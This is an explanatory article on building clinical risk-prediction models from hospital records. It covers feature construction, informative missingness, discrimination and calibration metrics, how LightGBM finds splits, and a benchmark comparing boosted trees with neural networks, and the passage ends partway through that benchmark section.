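# Gradient-boosted trees and deep models for clinical risk prediction

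## Patient records as tables, and how a risk prediction is judged

Clinical risk prediction means estimating the probability of a later event, such as death, readmission or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), from a patient's existing hospital records. Staff use the estimate to decide who needs closer watching and who can safely go home. The models usually use the structured part of the electronic health record: diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and vital signs, each with a time. Logistic regression was the usual method for decades, but many teams now use gradient-boosted decision trees (boosted trees), which are sums of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. LightGBM, an open-source program published in 2017, is a common implementation; the main alternatives are XGBoost and CatBoost. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026),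 in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, name XGBoost and LightGBM among the methods that have repeatedly ranked intensive-care patients by risk better than the older bedside scores. The main rivals to boosted trees are neural networks, the technology behind modern image and language systems.

### From record to row

In their ordinary form, all these methods need a table with one row per case and one column per variable, but a hospital record does not have that form. For example, Mrs Keller, an invented patient aged 71, arrives on a general medical ward with pneumonia at 18:40 on a Monday. Her record is a growing list of time-stamped entries from several computer systems. To turn it into a row, the model's builders have to specify a prediction time, a look-back window for the data used in the columns, an outcome, and a horizon within which the outcome counts.

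*Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (Sun, Engelhard and colleagues, 2024) uses a warning score that nurse managers at Duke University Hospital read at 8 am and 8 pm. The columns cover the previous 12 hours, and the outcome is a transfer to intensive care or death on the ward in the next 12. With these time windows, part of Mrs Keller's row for 8 am on Tuesday would look like this.

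| Column | What the record holds | Value in the row |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 71 | 71 |
| Pulse: mean, lowest, highest, last, count | 92 at 21:10, 104 at 01:30, 118 at 06:15 | 104.7, 92, 118, 118, 3 |
| Creatinine (a kidney marker): last, count | 1.4 mg/dL, filed at 23:10 | 1.4, 1 |
| Lactate (rises when tissues lack oxygen): last, count | Blood drawn at 07:20, result of 3.1 mmol/L filed at 08:25 | blank, 0 |
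| Lactate ordered | Order entered at 07:10 | 1 |
| Diabetes code from an earlier stay | Present | 1 |
| Outcome by 8 pm | Moves to intensive care at 15:00 | 1 |

The lactate cell is left blank because the result reached the record 25 minutes too late to be used, even though her blood was drawn before 8 am. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, advise model builders to use the filing time for the predictor columns, and the time of the blood draw when a laboratory result defines the outcome. When Ismukhamedova and colleagues applied the filing-time rule to the first six hours of intensive care, it removed about a tenth of the laboratory results and a slightly larger share of the bedside measurements.

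Diagnosis codes are a more serious problem because coders usually enter them for billing after the patient has gone home, so a pneumonia code from the current stay would carry information from the future into the training data. Codes from earlier stays are safe, and the look-back window for them may span years. Hardin and Reps (2021), in *Evaluating the impact of covariate lookback times*, point out that a longer window includes more history, but more patients' records do not reach back that far.

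Simple summaries like these quickly add many columns to a table. Ismukhamedova and colleagues took the mean, minimum, maximum, last value and count of each of 317 measurements, added age and sex, and had 1,587 columns.

### What is odd about these tables

Mrs Keller's row mixes years, beats per minute and yes-or-no codes, whereas the inputs from a photograph are all brightness values on one scale. Even one quantity can change units between systems; Albu and colleagues mention body length in centimetres for newborns and metres for adults. Many values are also heavily skewed. In the Duke data, the normal range for lactate ends at 2.2, but the team accepted values up to 20. For troponin, a sign of heart damage, the corresponding figures are 0.1 and 40.

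Diagnosis codes add hundreds of columns that are almost entirely zeros. Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records* that a zero is ambiguous, because a zero for diabetes can mean either that the patient does not have it or that another clinic diagnosed it and never shared the record.

The same patient can also have several rows. Mrs Keller already has one for Monday at 8 pm, with outcome 0. At Duke, 105,198 patients had 870,869 rows between them, and an event that occurred in 4.7% of patients followed only 0.6% of rows.

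Most laboratory values are missing because nobody ordered the test, and this oddity has the largest consequences. Doctors order lactate when a patient worries them. Over the first week of the stay, Duke's staff measured it at least once in 40% of the patients who deteriorated and in 14% of the others. This is called informative missingness, meaning that the absence of a value is evidence about the patient, and usually a good sign.

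In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, simply having the test ordered was associated with survival three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Most of these orders were associated with worse survival, but 22 were associated with better survival, including orders for cholesterol and prostate tests, which healthy people get at check-ups. Patients with a normal white-cell count taken at 4 am survived less often (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally high one taken at 4 pm (91.4%), since doctors rarely draw blood from healthy people at night.

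A model can use this signal directly. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a neural network for Korean ward patients. One used only age and vital signs, and the other also had a column recording whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results. The extra column raised the AUROC, a measure of ranking explained below, from 0.831 to 0.849. Filling the gaps with plausible values tends to destroy the signal. In the Duke comparison, estimating each missing result from the patient's other data was the worst strategy for all three types of model tested. The signal also depends on staff habits, so if a hospital measures lactate in everyone at admission, that order would not help predict risk.

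### Three ways to get from a row to a risk

Logistic regression gives each column a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. If p is the risk and x₁ to xₖ are the columns, the model is log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ. If heart rate has a weight of 0.03 per beat per minute, an increase of ten beats per minute multiplies the odds of the event by e^0.3, about 1.35, for every patient. The analyst has to build in anything more complicated by hand, such as the fact that potassium is dangerous when it is very low or very high. The analyst also has to put a number in every blank cell.

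A decision tree divides patients by a series of yes-or-no questions. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* that the fitting program tries the available columns and cut points, keeps the split that best separates the outcomes, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups until it meets a stopping rule. Each final group is called a leaf, and its share of events can serve as the predicted risk. Mrs Keller might fall in a leaf for "highest pulse above 110, lactate ordered"; if 12 of the 150 training rows there had the event, her predicted risk is 8%. Cut points depend only on the order of the values, so units and skew hardly matter. Single trees predict poorly. A deep tree can end with one patient in each leaf, and a slightly different sample of patients can produce a very different tree. Boosting is one way of combining many trees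 to reduce these problems.

A neural network passes the columns through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, and the last unit produces a probability. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The network can represent curves and combinations that nobody specified in advance, but it is sensitive to the scale of its inputs, so Ismukhamedova and colleagues standardised every numeric column and cut off values more than ten standard deviations from the mean. A recurrent network processes a patient's successive rows in order. At Duke, a recurrent network generally ranked patients better than a plain network or logistic regression did. Sun and colleagues did not try boosted trees.

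### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Suppose two models score the same eight invented patients, two of whom go on to deteriorate. Model B's risks are exactly twice Model A's.

| Patient | Model A | Model B | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 90% | yes |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | no |
| 3 | 35% | 70% | yes |
| 4 | 30% | 60% | no |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | no |
| 6 | 15% | 30% | no |
| 7 | 10% | 20% | no |
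| 8 | 5% | 10% | no |

Discrimination is the ability to rank patients who have the event above those who do not. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the 12 such pairs here, both models misorder only patients 2 and 3, so both have an AUROC of 11/12, or 0.92. Changing the scores without changing their order does not affect the AUROC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the extreme example of dividing every risk from a cancer model by 100. The AUROC stays the same, but no patient reaches the threshold for major surgery.

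The precision-recall area also depends only on the ranking. Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are followed by the event. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of events that the alerts catch. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. Both models score 0.83 by the usual approximation. Random guessing scores about the event rate, which is 0.25 here and would be 0.006 on the Duke rows. Many researchers prefer this measure for rare events because they think the AUROC makes a model look better than it is. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues disagree, arguing that the precision-recall area ignores patients for whom the model correctly gave no alert and that it changes with the event rate. Whichever side is right, precision-recall areas from two hospitals with different event rates are not directly comparable.

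Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. Of patients given a risk of 20%, about 20% should have the event. Calibration-in-the-large measures whether the risks are right on average. Model A's risks add up to 2 expected events, which matches the 2 that happened, while Model B's add up to 4. The calibration slope measures whether the risks are spread correctly. It is the weight in a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk, and it should be 1. A slope below 1 means the risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. For example, if a model gives half the patients 2% and half 60%, and the true rates are 5% and 40%, the slope is about 0.6. In practice, eight patients are far too few to estimate these measures. For a full calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk, a common suggestion is at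 least 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.131 and Model B scores 0.175. Predicting the event rate of 25% for everyone would score 0.188, so doubling the risks costs Model B most of the improvement its ranking would otherwise give over that baseline. When events are rare, even a constant prediction scores close to 0 (about 0.006 on the Duke rows), so a model's score is meaningful only when compared with that of a constant prediction.

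Miscalibration can affect patients when care depends on a risk threshold. If the ward responds to any risk of 30% or more, Model A raises four alerts and Model B raises six for the same two events, so positive predictive value falls from 50% to 33%. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a real example involving two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. The models had similar AUROCs (0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham), but QRISK2 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

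Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is. An alert that catches 80% of events and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else has a positive predictive value of 28% at the Duke per-patient event rate of 4.7%, but under 5% at the per-row rate of 0.6%. A reader therefore needs to know whether an evaluation counts patients or rows. Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement. Acting at a risk of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one.

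### Which patients the test uses

These figures each describe a model's performance on a particular group of patients, and the choice of group can matter more than the choice of model. The most common design is a random split, in which the developers set aside perhaps a fifth of the patients for testing before they train the model. They have to split the data by patient. If they split the rows at random instead, one patient's Monday row can end up in the training data and her Tuesday row in the test data, and the result will look better than it should.

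A split by time trains the model on earlier years and tests it on later ones, which is closer to how a hospital would use it. This exposes the model to changes in treatment and record-keeping, such as a switch to a new diagnosis coding system. A split by hospital tests the model on patients from a hospital or health system that supplied no training data. This is external validation, although some statisticians also use the term for tests on later patients at the same hospital. Calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average prediction with the event rate, is a serious test only for splits by time or hospital, because in a random split the two match almost automatically.

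A model's performance can drop steeply at other hospitals. Ismukhamedova and colleagues trained a neural network on records from one Boston hospital to predict death within 30 days. The version using only structured records had an AUROC of 0.897 on a random split of those patients. Without retraining, their models reached 0.833 in Bern, 0.774 at Stanford and 0.727 across 208 other American hospitals. Part of the drop at Bern and Stanford may be because neither database gives a time of death, so the team had to approximate it.

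Boosted trees became a standard choice for tables like Mrs Keller's while neural networks were overtaking older methods on images and text. Neural networks pretrained on large numbers of tables now lead the general benchmarks for tabular data. Why did boosted trees become a standard choice for tables, and do the reasons still hold for patient records, where the probabilities have to be right and the next patient may be in another hospital?

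## How LightGBM learns a risk from a patient table

A random forest grows each decision tree separately on a random resample of the patients and combines their predictions, whereas boosting grows the trees in sequence. AdaBoost, a boosting method from 1997, gave extra weight to the cases that the previous tree had misclassified. In 2001 Jerome Friedman published gradient boosting, a more general method that works with any smooth measure of error. Gradient boosting computes the slope of the error for every case and fits the next tree to those slopes, as Wright and colleagues explain. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are all versions of Friedman's method.

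### From errors to leaf values

For a yes-or-no outcome, the model keeps a running score F for each patient, which is the log-odds of the event. The risk is p = 1 / (1 + e^−F). Before the first tree, everyone has the same score, the log-odds of the event rate in the training data. If a quarter of the patients had the event, that score is log(0.25 / 0.75), or −1.10. Each tree then adds a number that depends on the leaf in which the patient falls:

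F(x) = F₀ + η × [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)]

Here fₘ(x) is the value of patient x's leaf in tree m, and η is the learning rate, a small constant that shrinks every tree's contribution.

The usual measure of error is the log-loss. With y = 1 for an event and y = 0 otherwise, it is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. At a predicted risk of 25%, a patient who stays well adds 0.29 to the total and a patient who deteriorates adds 1.39. In terms of the score, the same quantity is log(1 + e^F) − yF, and differentiating it twice gives two simple results:

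- gradient: g = p − y
- second derivative: h = p(1 − p)

The gradient is the predicted risk minus the outcome, which is 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 if not. For a patient with a predicted risk of 25%, the gradient is −0.75 if the patient deteriorates, so raising the score reduces the loss, and 0.25 if the patient stays well. The second derivative is how fast the gradient changes as the score moves, and it is largest at a predicted risk of 50%.

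Suppose a leaf adds the same number w to the score of every patient in it, and let G and H be the sums of g and h over those patients. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, approximate the resulting change in the log-loss by Gw + ½Hw², a technique they trace to earlier work by Friedman and colleagues. They add a penalty of ½λw² to discourage large leaf values. The total is smallest where its slope, G + (H + λ)w, equals zero, so the best leaf value is:

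w = −G / (H + λ)

Putting this value back into the expression gives −½G² / (H + λ). A split replaces one leaf with two, so its gain is the difference between the old total and the new one, where L and R stand for the left and right groups:

gain = ½ × [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ)]

Chen and Guestrin also subtract a fixed penalty for the extra leaf, which the example below sets to zero. Their formula includes the factor of one half, but their algorithm listings omit it. Omitting it doubles every gain, so the same split still has the largest gain, but a minimum gain chosen by the analyst would have a different meaning.

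### One split by hand

In an invented example, two of eight patients deteriorate, so the starting risk is 0.25. LightGBM tests a cut at a lactate of 2.2 mmol/L. The five patients below the cut all stay well. Of the three above it, one stays well and two deteriorate. With λ = 1, the sums are as follows.

| | Left: lactate up to 2.2 | Right: lactate above 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (events) | 5 (0) | 3 (2) |
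| G | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = −1.25 |
| H | 5 × 0.1875 = 0.9375 | 3 × 0.1875 = 0.5625 |
| Leaf value | −1.25 / 1.9375 = −0.645 | 1.25 / 1.5625 = 0.8 |
| New score, with η = 0.1 | −1.099 − 0.065 = −1.163 | −1.099 + 0.08 = −1.019 |
| New risk | 23.8% | 26.5% |

Over all eight patients G is zero, because the starting risk equals the event rate, so the gain is ½ × (1.5625 / 1.9375 + 1.5625 / 1.5625), which is 0.90, or 1.81 without the factor of one half. The program computes the gain for every available cut in every column and keeps the cut with the largest. A cut that put one event and three non-events on each side would have a gain of 0, and one that separated the two events from all the non-events would have a gain of 1.35.

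Adding the full leaf values, without the learning rate, would reduce the total log-loss of the eight patients from 4.50 to 3.07. This fall of 1.43 matches the approximation to two decimal places. Subtracting the penalty of 0.53 on the two leaf values leaves the gain of 0.90.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first tree changes the risks only slightly. The program then recomputes g and h from the new risks and fits the second tree to them. If that tree used the same cut, its leaf values would be slightly smaller (−0.624 and 0.760) because the errors are smaller, and the risks would move to 22.7% and 28.0%. If the program kept repeating this cut, the risk on the right would approach 67%, the event rate in that group, and the risk on the left would approach zero. Five patients without an event don't show that the risk is zero, so training has to stop well before that point.

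The example changes two of LightGBM's default settings. *Parameters*, LightGBM's reference page, gives a default minimum of 20 rows per leaf, which would prevent any split of the eight patients. The default λ is 0, which would make the leaf values −1.33 and 2.22, much further from zero than the penalised ones.

### A patient without a lactate result

We now add a ninth patient, who stays well and has no lactate result, and keep the starting risk at 0.25 for simplicity. Chen and Guestrin handle missing values by giving every split a default direction, learned from the data. The program calculates the gain twice, once with the missing cases on the left and once with them on the right.

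| Ninth patient goes | G and H on the left | G and H on the right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.5 and 1.125 | −1.25 and 0.5625 | 1.02 |
| Right | 1.25 and 0.9375 | −1.0 and 0.75 | 0.68 |

Sending missing values left gives the larger gain, so the split does this in training and for all future patients. The missing lactate values don't need to be imputed. If patients without a lactate result mostly do well, the trees will also tend to group them with patients whose lactate is normal, which captures some of the informative missingness in hospital data. Each split has its own default direction, so a missing value can lower the predicted risk in one branch and raise it in another.

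The learned direction reflects the typical reason for a blank, which may not apply to a particular patient. Mrs Keller's lactate was blank at 8 am because the laboratory had not yet filed the result, while most blanks in the training data would come from patients for whom nobody ordered the test. A split on lactate alone would send her left with them. Her row also has a column, which whoever builds the table has to supply, recording that a doctor ordered lactate. A tree that splits on this column first can treat her differently.

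A more serious problem arises when a column is complete in the training data but has gaps later. AlbertoEAF (2020) asked about this case on the project's discussion page, in *What happens with missing values during prediction?* Guolin Ke, LightGBM's lead author, replied that the program converts such a missing number to zero. If every training row had a pulse and a monitor feed later failed, the model would treat the patient as having a pulse of 0. Ke agreed that the mean or median would be a better substitute but left users to fill it in. A hospital using LightGBM should check for such columns before the model goes live, because the model will still return a risk that looks normal when the value is missing.

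### What LightGBM added

Most of the computing time in boosting goes into finding splits. An exact search sorts each column and tries a cut between every pair of neighbouring values, for every leaf of every tree. *LightGBM* (Ke, Meng and colleagues, 2017) combined several ways of reducing this work. The sampling and bundling methods described below were new, and the others came from earlier research.

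**Histogram bins.** Before training, LightGBM groups the values in each column into at most 255 bins. To split a leaf, it adds up the gradients and second derivatives in each bin and tries only the boundaries between bins. Even in a table as long as Duke's, a column would have at most 254 candidate cuts. Most clinical measurements lose little precision from this grouping. For example, a lactate between 0 and 20, recorded to one decimal place, has only 201 possible values. LightGBM's *Features*, an overview of the program's design, explains that after a split the program can add up the bins for only the smaller child, then subtract those sums from the parent's to get the larger child's.

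**Leaf-wise growth.** LightGBM always splits the leaf with the largest gain, whatever its depth, until the tree reaches its maximum number of leaves (31 by default). Many other programs grow a tree level by level, splitting every leaf at one depth before going deeper. For the same number of leaves, leaf-wise growth usually fits the training data more closely. However, the trees can become deep and lopsided, with many splits within one small group of patients, so the method overfits more easily when data are scarce.

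**One-sided gradient sampling.** A row has a small gradient when the model already predicts it well. LightGBM can keep all the rows with large gradients and only a random sample of the others, with extra weight on the sampled rows. If it keeps the top 5% and a random sample equal to another 5% of the table, each sampled row gets a weight of 19, because the sample represents the remaining 95%. This suits rare events. At the start of training on the Duke rows, with an event rate of 0.6%, each event row would have a gradient of −0.994 and every other row one of 0.006, so the top 5% would include all the events. On a web-search dataset, Ke and colleagues found that their method ranked results better than ordinary random sampling at all seven sampling rates they tried, from 10% to 40%. The sampling error shrinks as the table grows, so the method is best suited to very large tables. LightGBM now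 leaves it off by default.

**Exclusive feature bundling.** Many of the diagnosis-code columns in a hospital table are rarely non-zero in the same row. By default, LightGBM combines such columns into bundles, each stored as a single column. Ke and colleagues give the example of one column with values from 0 to 10 and another with values from 0 to 20. Adding 10 to the second column's values lets the two share a column that runs from 0 to 30 while keeping their values distinct. Nobody knows a fast exact method for finding the smallest number of bundles, so LightGBM uses a fast approximate one.

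**Categorical splits.** A column such as the admitting ward has no natural order. Ten wards can be divided into two groups in 511 ways. LightGBM sorts the wards by G / H, the sum of each ward's gradients divided by the sum of its second derivatives, and tries only the nine cuts along that order. Walter Fisher published the underlying result in 1958. Small categories can look extreme by chance, so LightGBM applies extra penalties to categorical splits. According to LightGBM's *Advanced Topics*, it treats a category that was absent from the training data as a missing value. A model that uses ward names would therefore lose that information at a hospital with different names.

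Ke and colleagues timed LightGBM on five large, non-medical public datasets covering insurance claims, flight delays, web searches and two data-mining contests. The table shows the average time in seconds to train one tree on a server with 24 processor cores.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | XGBoost, exact search | XGBoost, histograms | LightGBM without sampling and bundling | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
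| Insurance claims | 12 million | 4,228 | 10.85 | 2.63 | 6.07 | 0.28 |
| Flight delays | 10 million | 700 | 5.94 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Web search | 2 million | 136 | 5.55 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Contest, 2010 | 19 million | 29 million | 108.27 | out of memory | 39.85 | 2.85 |
| Contest, 2012 | 119 million | 54 million | 191.99 | out of memory | 168.26 | 12.67 |

The paper's headline speed-up of more than 20 times is relative to LightGBM without the two new methods, on the insurance data. Compared with XGBoost using histograms, LightGBM was about nine times as fast on that dataset, but only about twice as fast on the web-search data, which had few empty cells. Accuracy hardly changed, with an AUROC on the insurance data of 0.6093 for LightGBM and 0.6089 for XGBoost with histograms.

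These timings are mainly of historical interest, because all the main programs have changed since 2017 and XGBoost now also uses histograms by default. Most hospital tables are much smaller than these five, so the choice of program seldom decides whether a project is feasible. Speed is still useful because a team usually trains a model hundreds of times while comparing settings.

### How XGBoost and CatBoost differ

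XGBoost calculates leaf values, gains and default directions in the same way as LightGBM. By default it grows trees level by level and sets λ to 1, so its defaults are somewhat more conservative than LightGBM's. CatBoost, from the Russian company Yandex, differs more. Its default trees are symmetric: all nodes at the same depth use the same column and cut, so a tree of depth six applies the same six tests to every patient. It replaces a category such as the ward with a number based on the outcomes of patients in that category. To prevent a patient's own outcome from influencing that number, it puts the rows in random order and uses only earlier rows. An optional mode, ordered boosting, applies the same idea to the gradients by computing each row's error with a model trained only on the rows before it. By default, CatBoost treats missing numbers as smaller than every recorded value, and according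 to its *Missing values processing*, it always considers a split between missing and recorded values. These differences can matter on a particular dataset, but all three programs produce a sum of trees with a constant in each leaf.

### Controls on overfitting

A boosted model can keep reducing its error on the training patients long after it has stopped improving on new ones. The main protections limit the number of trees, the size of each tree and the size of each leaf value.

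The number of trees a model needs depends on the learning rate. LightGBM's defaults are 100 trees and a rate of 0.1. A lower rate reduces each tree's influence, so the model needs more trees, but later trees can correct the mistakes of earlier ones. LightGBM's *Parameters Tuning*, the project's advice to users, recommends a small rate with many trees for better accuracy. The number of trees can then be set by early stopping, which checks predictions on a separate validation set after each tree and ends training when they have not improved for a chosen number of rounds. Early stopping is off by default. In hospital data, the validation rows have to come from different patients than the training rows, or training will stop too late.

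The same guide names three main settings for the trees: the maximum number of leaves, the minimum number of rows in a leaf and the maximum depth. A tree seven levels deep can have up to 128 leaves, but the guide warns that allowing 127 may cause overfitting with leaf-wise growth and suggests that 70 or 80 may work better. For a large dataset, it suggests a minimum of hundreds or thousands of rows per leaf.

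That last piece of advice matters especially for rare clinical events. Suppose a leaf holds 20 rows with a predicted risk of 0.6%, the Duke rate, and one of them is an event. G is then 20 × 0.006 − 1, or −0.88, and H is only 0.12. With the default λ of 0, the leaf value is 7.4. Even with a learning rate of 0.1, this tree would double the odds for every future patient who falls in the leaf, because of a single event. With λ = 1, the leaf value is 0.79 and the odds rise by only 8%. The minimum also counts rows rather than patients. Duke's patients averaged about eight rows each, so 20 rows could come from two or three people.

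LightGBM can also limit overfitting by building each tree from a random subset of the rows, the columns or both, so that no single patient or measurement dominates all the trees. Chen and Guestrin report user feedback that sampling columns prevents overfitting better than sampling rows.

An analyst can also add medical knowledge through a monotone constraint, which prevents the predicted risk from falling as a chosen column rises. With this constraint on lactate, the model cannot learn from a few unusual patients that a lactate of 6 is safer than one of 5. The constraint would be a poor choice for potassium, which is dangerous at both extremes. LightGBM also has an option that gives rare events more weight in training, but according to its documentation, the resulting probabilities are poor.

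### What follows from cuts and constants

The formula for F implies that boosted trees use a numeric column only to test whether its value is above or below a cut, and that each leaf adds a constant.

First, an increasing transformation of a column leaves the predictions unchanged. If the analyst replaces lactate with its logarithm, the patients with a lactate of at most 2.2 are exactly those with a log-lactate of at most log 2.2. The same divisions of the patients are still possible, with the same G and H on each side, so the gains, the chosen splits and the leaf values stay the same. Skewed measurements such as troponin therefore need no special treatment. In logistic regression, by contrast, taking the logarithm changes the shape of the relation between the measurement and the risk.

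Binning makes the trees slightly sensitive to whether a variable is on its original or logarithmic scale. If the nearest training lactate values on either side of a cut are 1.8 and 2.6, LightGBM places the cut halfway between them, at 2.2. On the logarithmic scale, the halfway point corresponds to 2.16. Both cuts divide the training patients the same way, but a new patient with a lactate of 2.18 would go left in the first model and right in the second.

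The property also holds only if the same transformation is applied in training and in use. If a hospital trains a model with creatinine in mg/dL and its laboratory later switches to µmol/L, Mrs Keller's 1.4 becomes 124, which is above any cut the model is likely to have learned. The model would then treat nearly everyone as having severe kidney failure.

The second property is that predictions are constant beyond the outermost cut. Suppose the highest lactate cut in any tree is 9.5. Lactates of 10 and 18 then fall on the same side of every lactate cut. If two patients with these values have otherwise identical rows, they reach the same leaf in every tree and have the same predicted risk. A logistic regression with a weight of 0.2 per mmol/L would give the second patient about five times the odds of the first. The minimum leaf size can make the flat region start at a lower lactate, because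 each cut has to leave enough training rows beyond it.

If a nurse mistypes a pulse of 118 as 1,180, a boosted model treats it like any other very high pulse, whereas a logistic regression could produce an absurd risk. But this is a drawback when the extreme values are real. In a unit with much sicker patients than those in the training data, the model cannot use a measurement to distinguish very ill from extremely ill patients if their values all lie beyond its last cut. The model gives no warning that these patients differ from those in its training data, and its predictions for them can look ordinary.

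LightGBM's optional linear trees fit a linear equation in each leaf instead of a constant. Predictions can then continue to rise or fall beyond the last cut. The documentation recommends putting the columns on similar scales before training.

### Practical appeal

Because of these properties, a hospital team can skip much of the usual data preparation. The team still has to turn the records into a table, but it can leave measurements in their original units and missing values blank. With a standard neural network, the team would also have to choose how to fill in the missing values and rescale the columns, and reproduce those choices exactly when the model runs on live data.

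Training and prediction also run on ordinary processors. A default LightGBM model has 100 trees with at most 31 leaves each, so a prediction requires at most 30 comparisons per tree, usually far fewer, and then a sum. LightGBM can export the model as if-then statements in C++ code, which a hospital's software supplier can include in an existing system. It can also divide a patient's score into contributions from each column, known as SHAP values. These describe how the model reached its score, so a large contribution from lactate does not mean that lowering the lactate would help the patient.

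LightGBM has many settings, but the learning rate, the number of trees, the number of leaves and the minimum leaf size matter most. Since each training run is short, a team can try many combinations. The software is free to use, and development continues. According to the project's home page, *Light Gradient Boosting Machine*, LightGBM moved out of Microsoft's code repository in March 2026 but kept the same maintainers.

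Boosted trees first became popular through competition results. Chen and Guestrin looked at 29 winning solutions that the contest website Kaggle published on its blog in 2015. Seventeen used XGBoost, eight of them with no other type of model, and 11 used deep neural networks. The tasks included sales forecasts, malware detection and particle physics. Contest results show that a method works well when skilled people use it, but they cannot show why, since the winners also differed in how they prepared their data. One common explanation, which Marton (2026) argues for in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, is that single-column cuts suit tables because each column often has its own direct relation to the outcome. Researchers can test this claim by altering the tables and seeing which models perform worse.

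## The 45-dataset experiment on why trees beat neural networks

Around 2020, several research teams published neural networks designed for tables, and each reported outperforming boosted trees on datasets it had chosen itself. *Tabular Data* (Shwartz-Ziv and Armon, 2021) compared four of these networks with XGBoost on 11 datasets, nine of which came from the papers that had introduced three of the networks. On eight of the 11, XGBoost did better than the networks whose own papers had not used that dataset. For example, TabNet had a lower error than XGBoost on all three datasets from its own paper, but its loss was about 20% higher on two datasets from another network's paper. Combining the predictions of XGBoost and the networks gave the best results.

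This comparison cast doubt on the networks but did not explain why trees did well. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux built a larger benchmark and then altered its tables to look for the reasons. Their accuracy results cover networks available in 2022, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### How the benchmark worked

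The team chose 45 datasets, mostly from the public collection OpenML, covering subjects such as electricity prices, house sales, credit default and particle physics. Each had at least 3,000 rows, 4 to 499 columns, and at least ten times as many rows as columns. The columns had to measure different kinds of things, which ruled out images. The team also excluded time series, artificial data and games such as poker, in which the columns fully determine the outcome. It dropped a dataset as too easy if a single tree or a simple regression came within 5% of both a standard network and standard boosted trees.

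The team then simplified the tables by removing columns with many missing values, and then every row that still had a missing value. For yes-or-no outcomes, it kept equal numbers of each class. It also capped the training data at 10,000 rows.

The tree models were random forests, the boosted trees in the scikit-learn software library, and XGBoost. The team did not test LightGBM, but the scikit-learn program they used for tables with categorical columns is modelled on it. The four networks were a plain network of the kind described earlier, ResNet, FT-Transformer, and SAINT. ResNet adds shortcuts between layers. FT-Transformer converts each column separately into a list of numbers, then combines the columns with attention, the mechanism behind language models. SAINT uses attention between rows as well as columns.

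Comparisons like this can mislead when one model is tuned more carefully than another. The team therefore tried about 400 random combinations of settings for each model on each dataset, starting from the defaults. For each number of trials, it chose the combination with the best validation score among them and recorded its test score. The searches took 20,000 hours of computing.

Tree models outperformed neural networks at every number of trials, and the gap was still wide after hundreds of trials. The gap was narrower on tables with only numeric columns, but most of it remained, so categorical columns were not the networks' main problem. The trees' lead was even larger when both had the same computing time, although the networks ran on GPUs and the trees on CPUs.

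The team scored each model on each dataset from roughly 0, for a weak result, to 1, for the best. On numeric classification datasets, boosted trees scored about 0.13 higher than FT-Transformer and 0.18 higher than ResNet after 20 trials, according to a regression in the appendix. The scale magnifies small differences, though. On about half of these datasets, the raw accuracies of all the models were within about three percentage points of each other.

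### Altering the tables

To find out why trees did better, Grinsztajn and colleagues changed one property of the tables at a time, testing four models on up to 15 numeric classification tables. If a change lowered the trees' scores more than the networks', the property it removed was probably part of the trees' advantage. The figures below are sums of the regression coefficients they reported. Each is a change in the 0-to-1 score, but the units differ between columns, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

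| Model | Smoothing the outcome, per unit | Adding as many noise columns as real ones | Rotating the columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | −0.71 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Random forest | −0.61 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| FT-Transformer | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| ResNet | −0.39 | −0.26 | −0.02 |

**Smoothing the outcome.** The team replaced each outcome in the training data with a weighted average of the outcomes of similar rows, weighting the most similar rows most heavily. They left the test outcomes unchanged. If six patients have lactates of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5, and only the last three deteriorate, averaging each outcome with its immediate neighbours turns the sudden step of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into a more gradual rise of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1.

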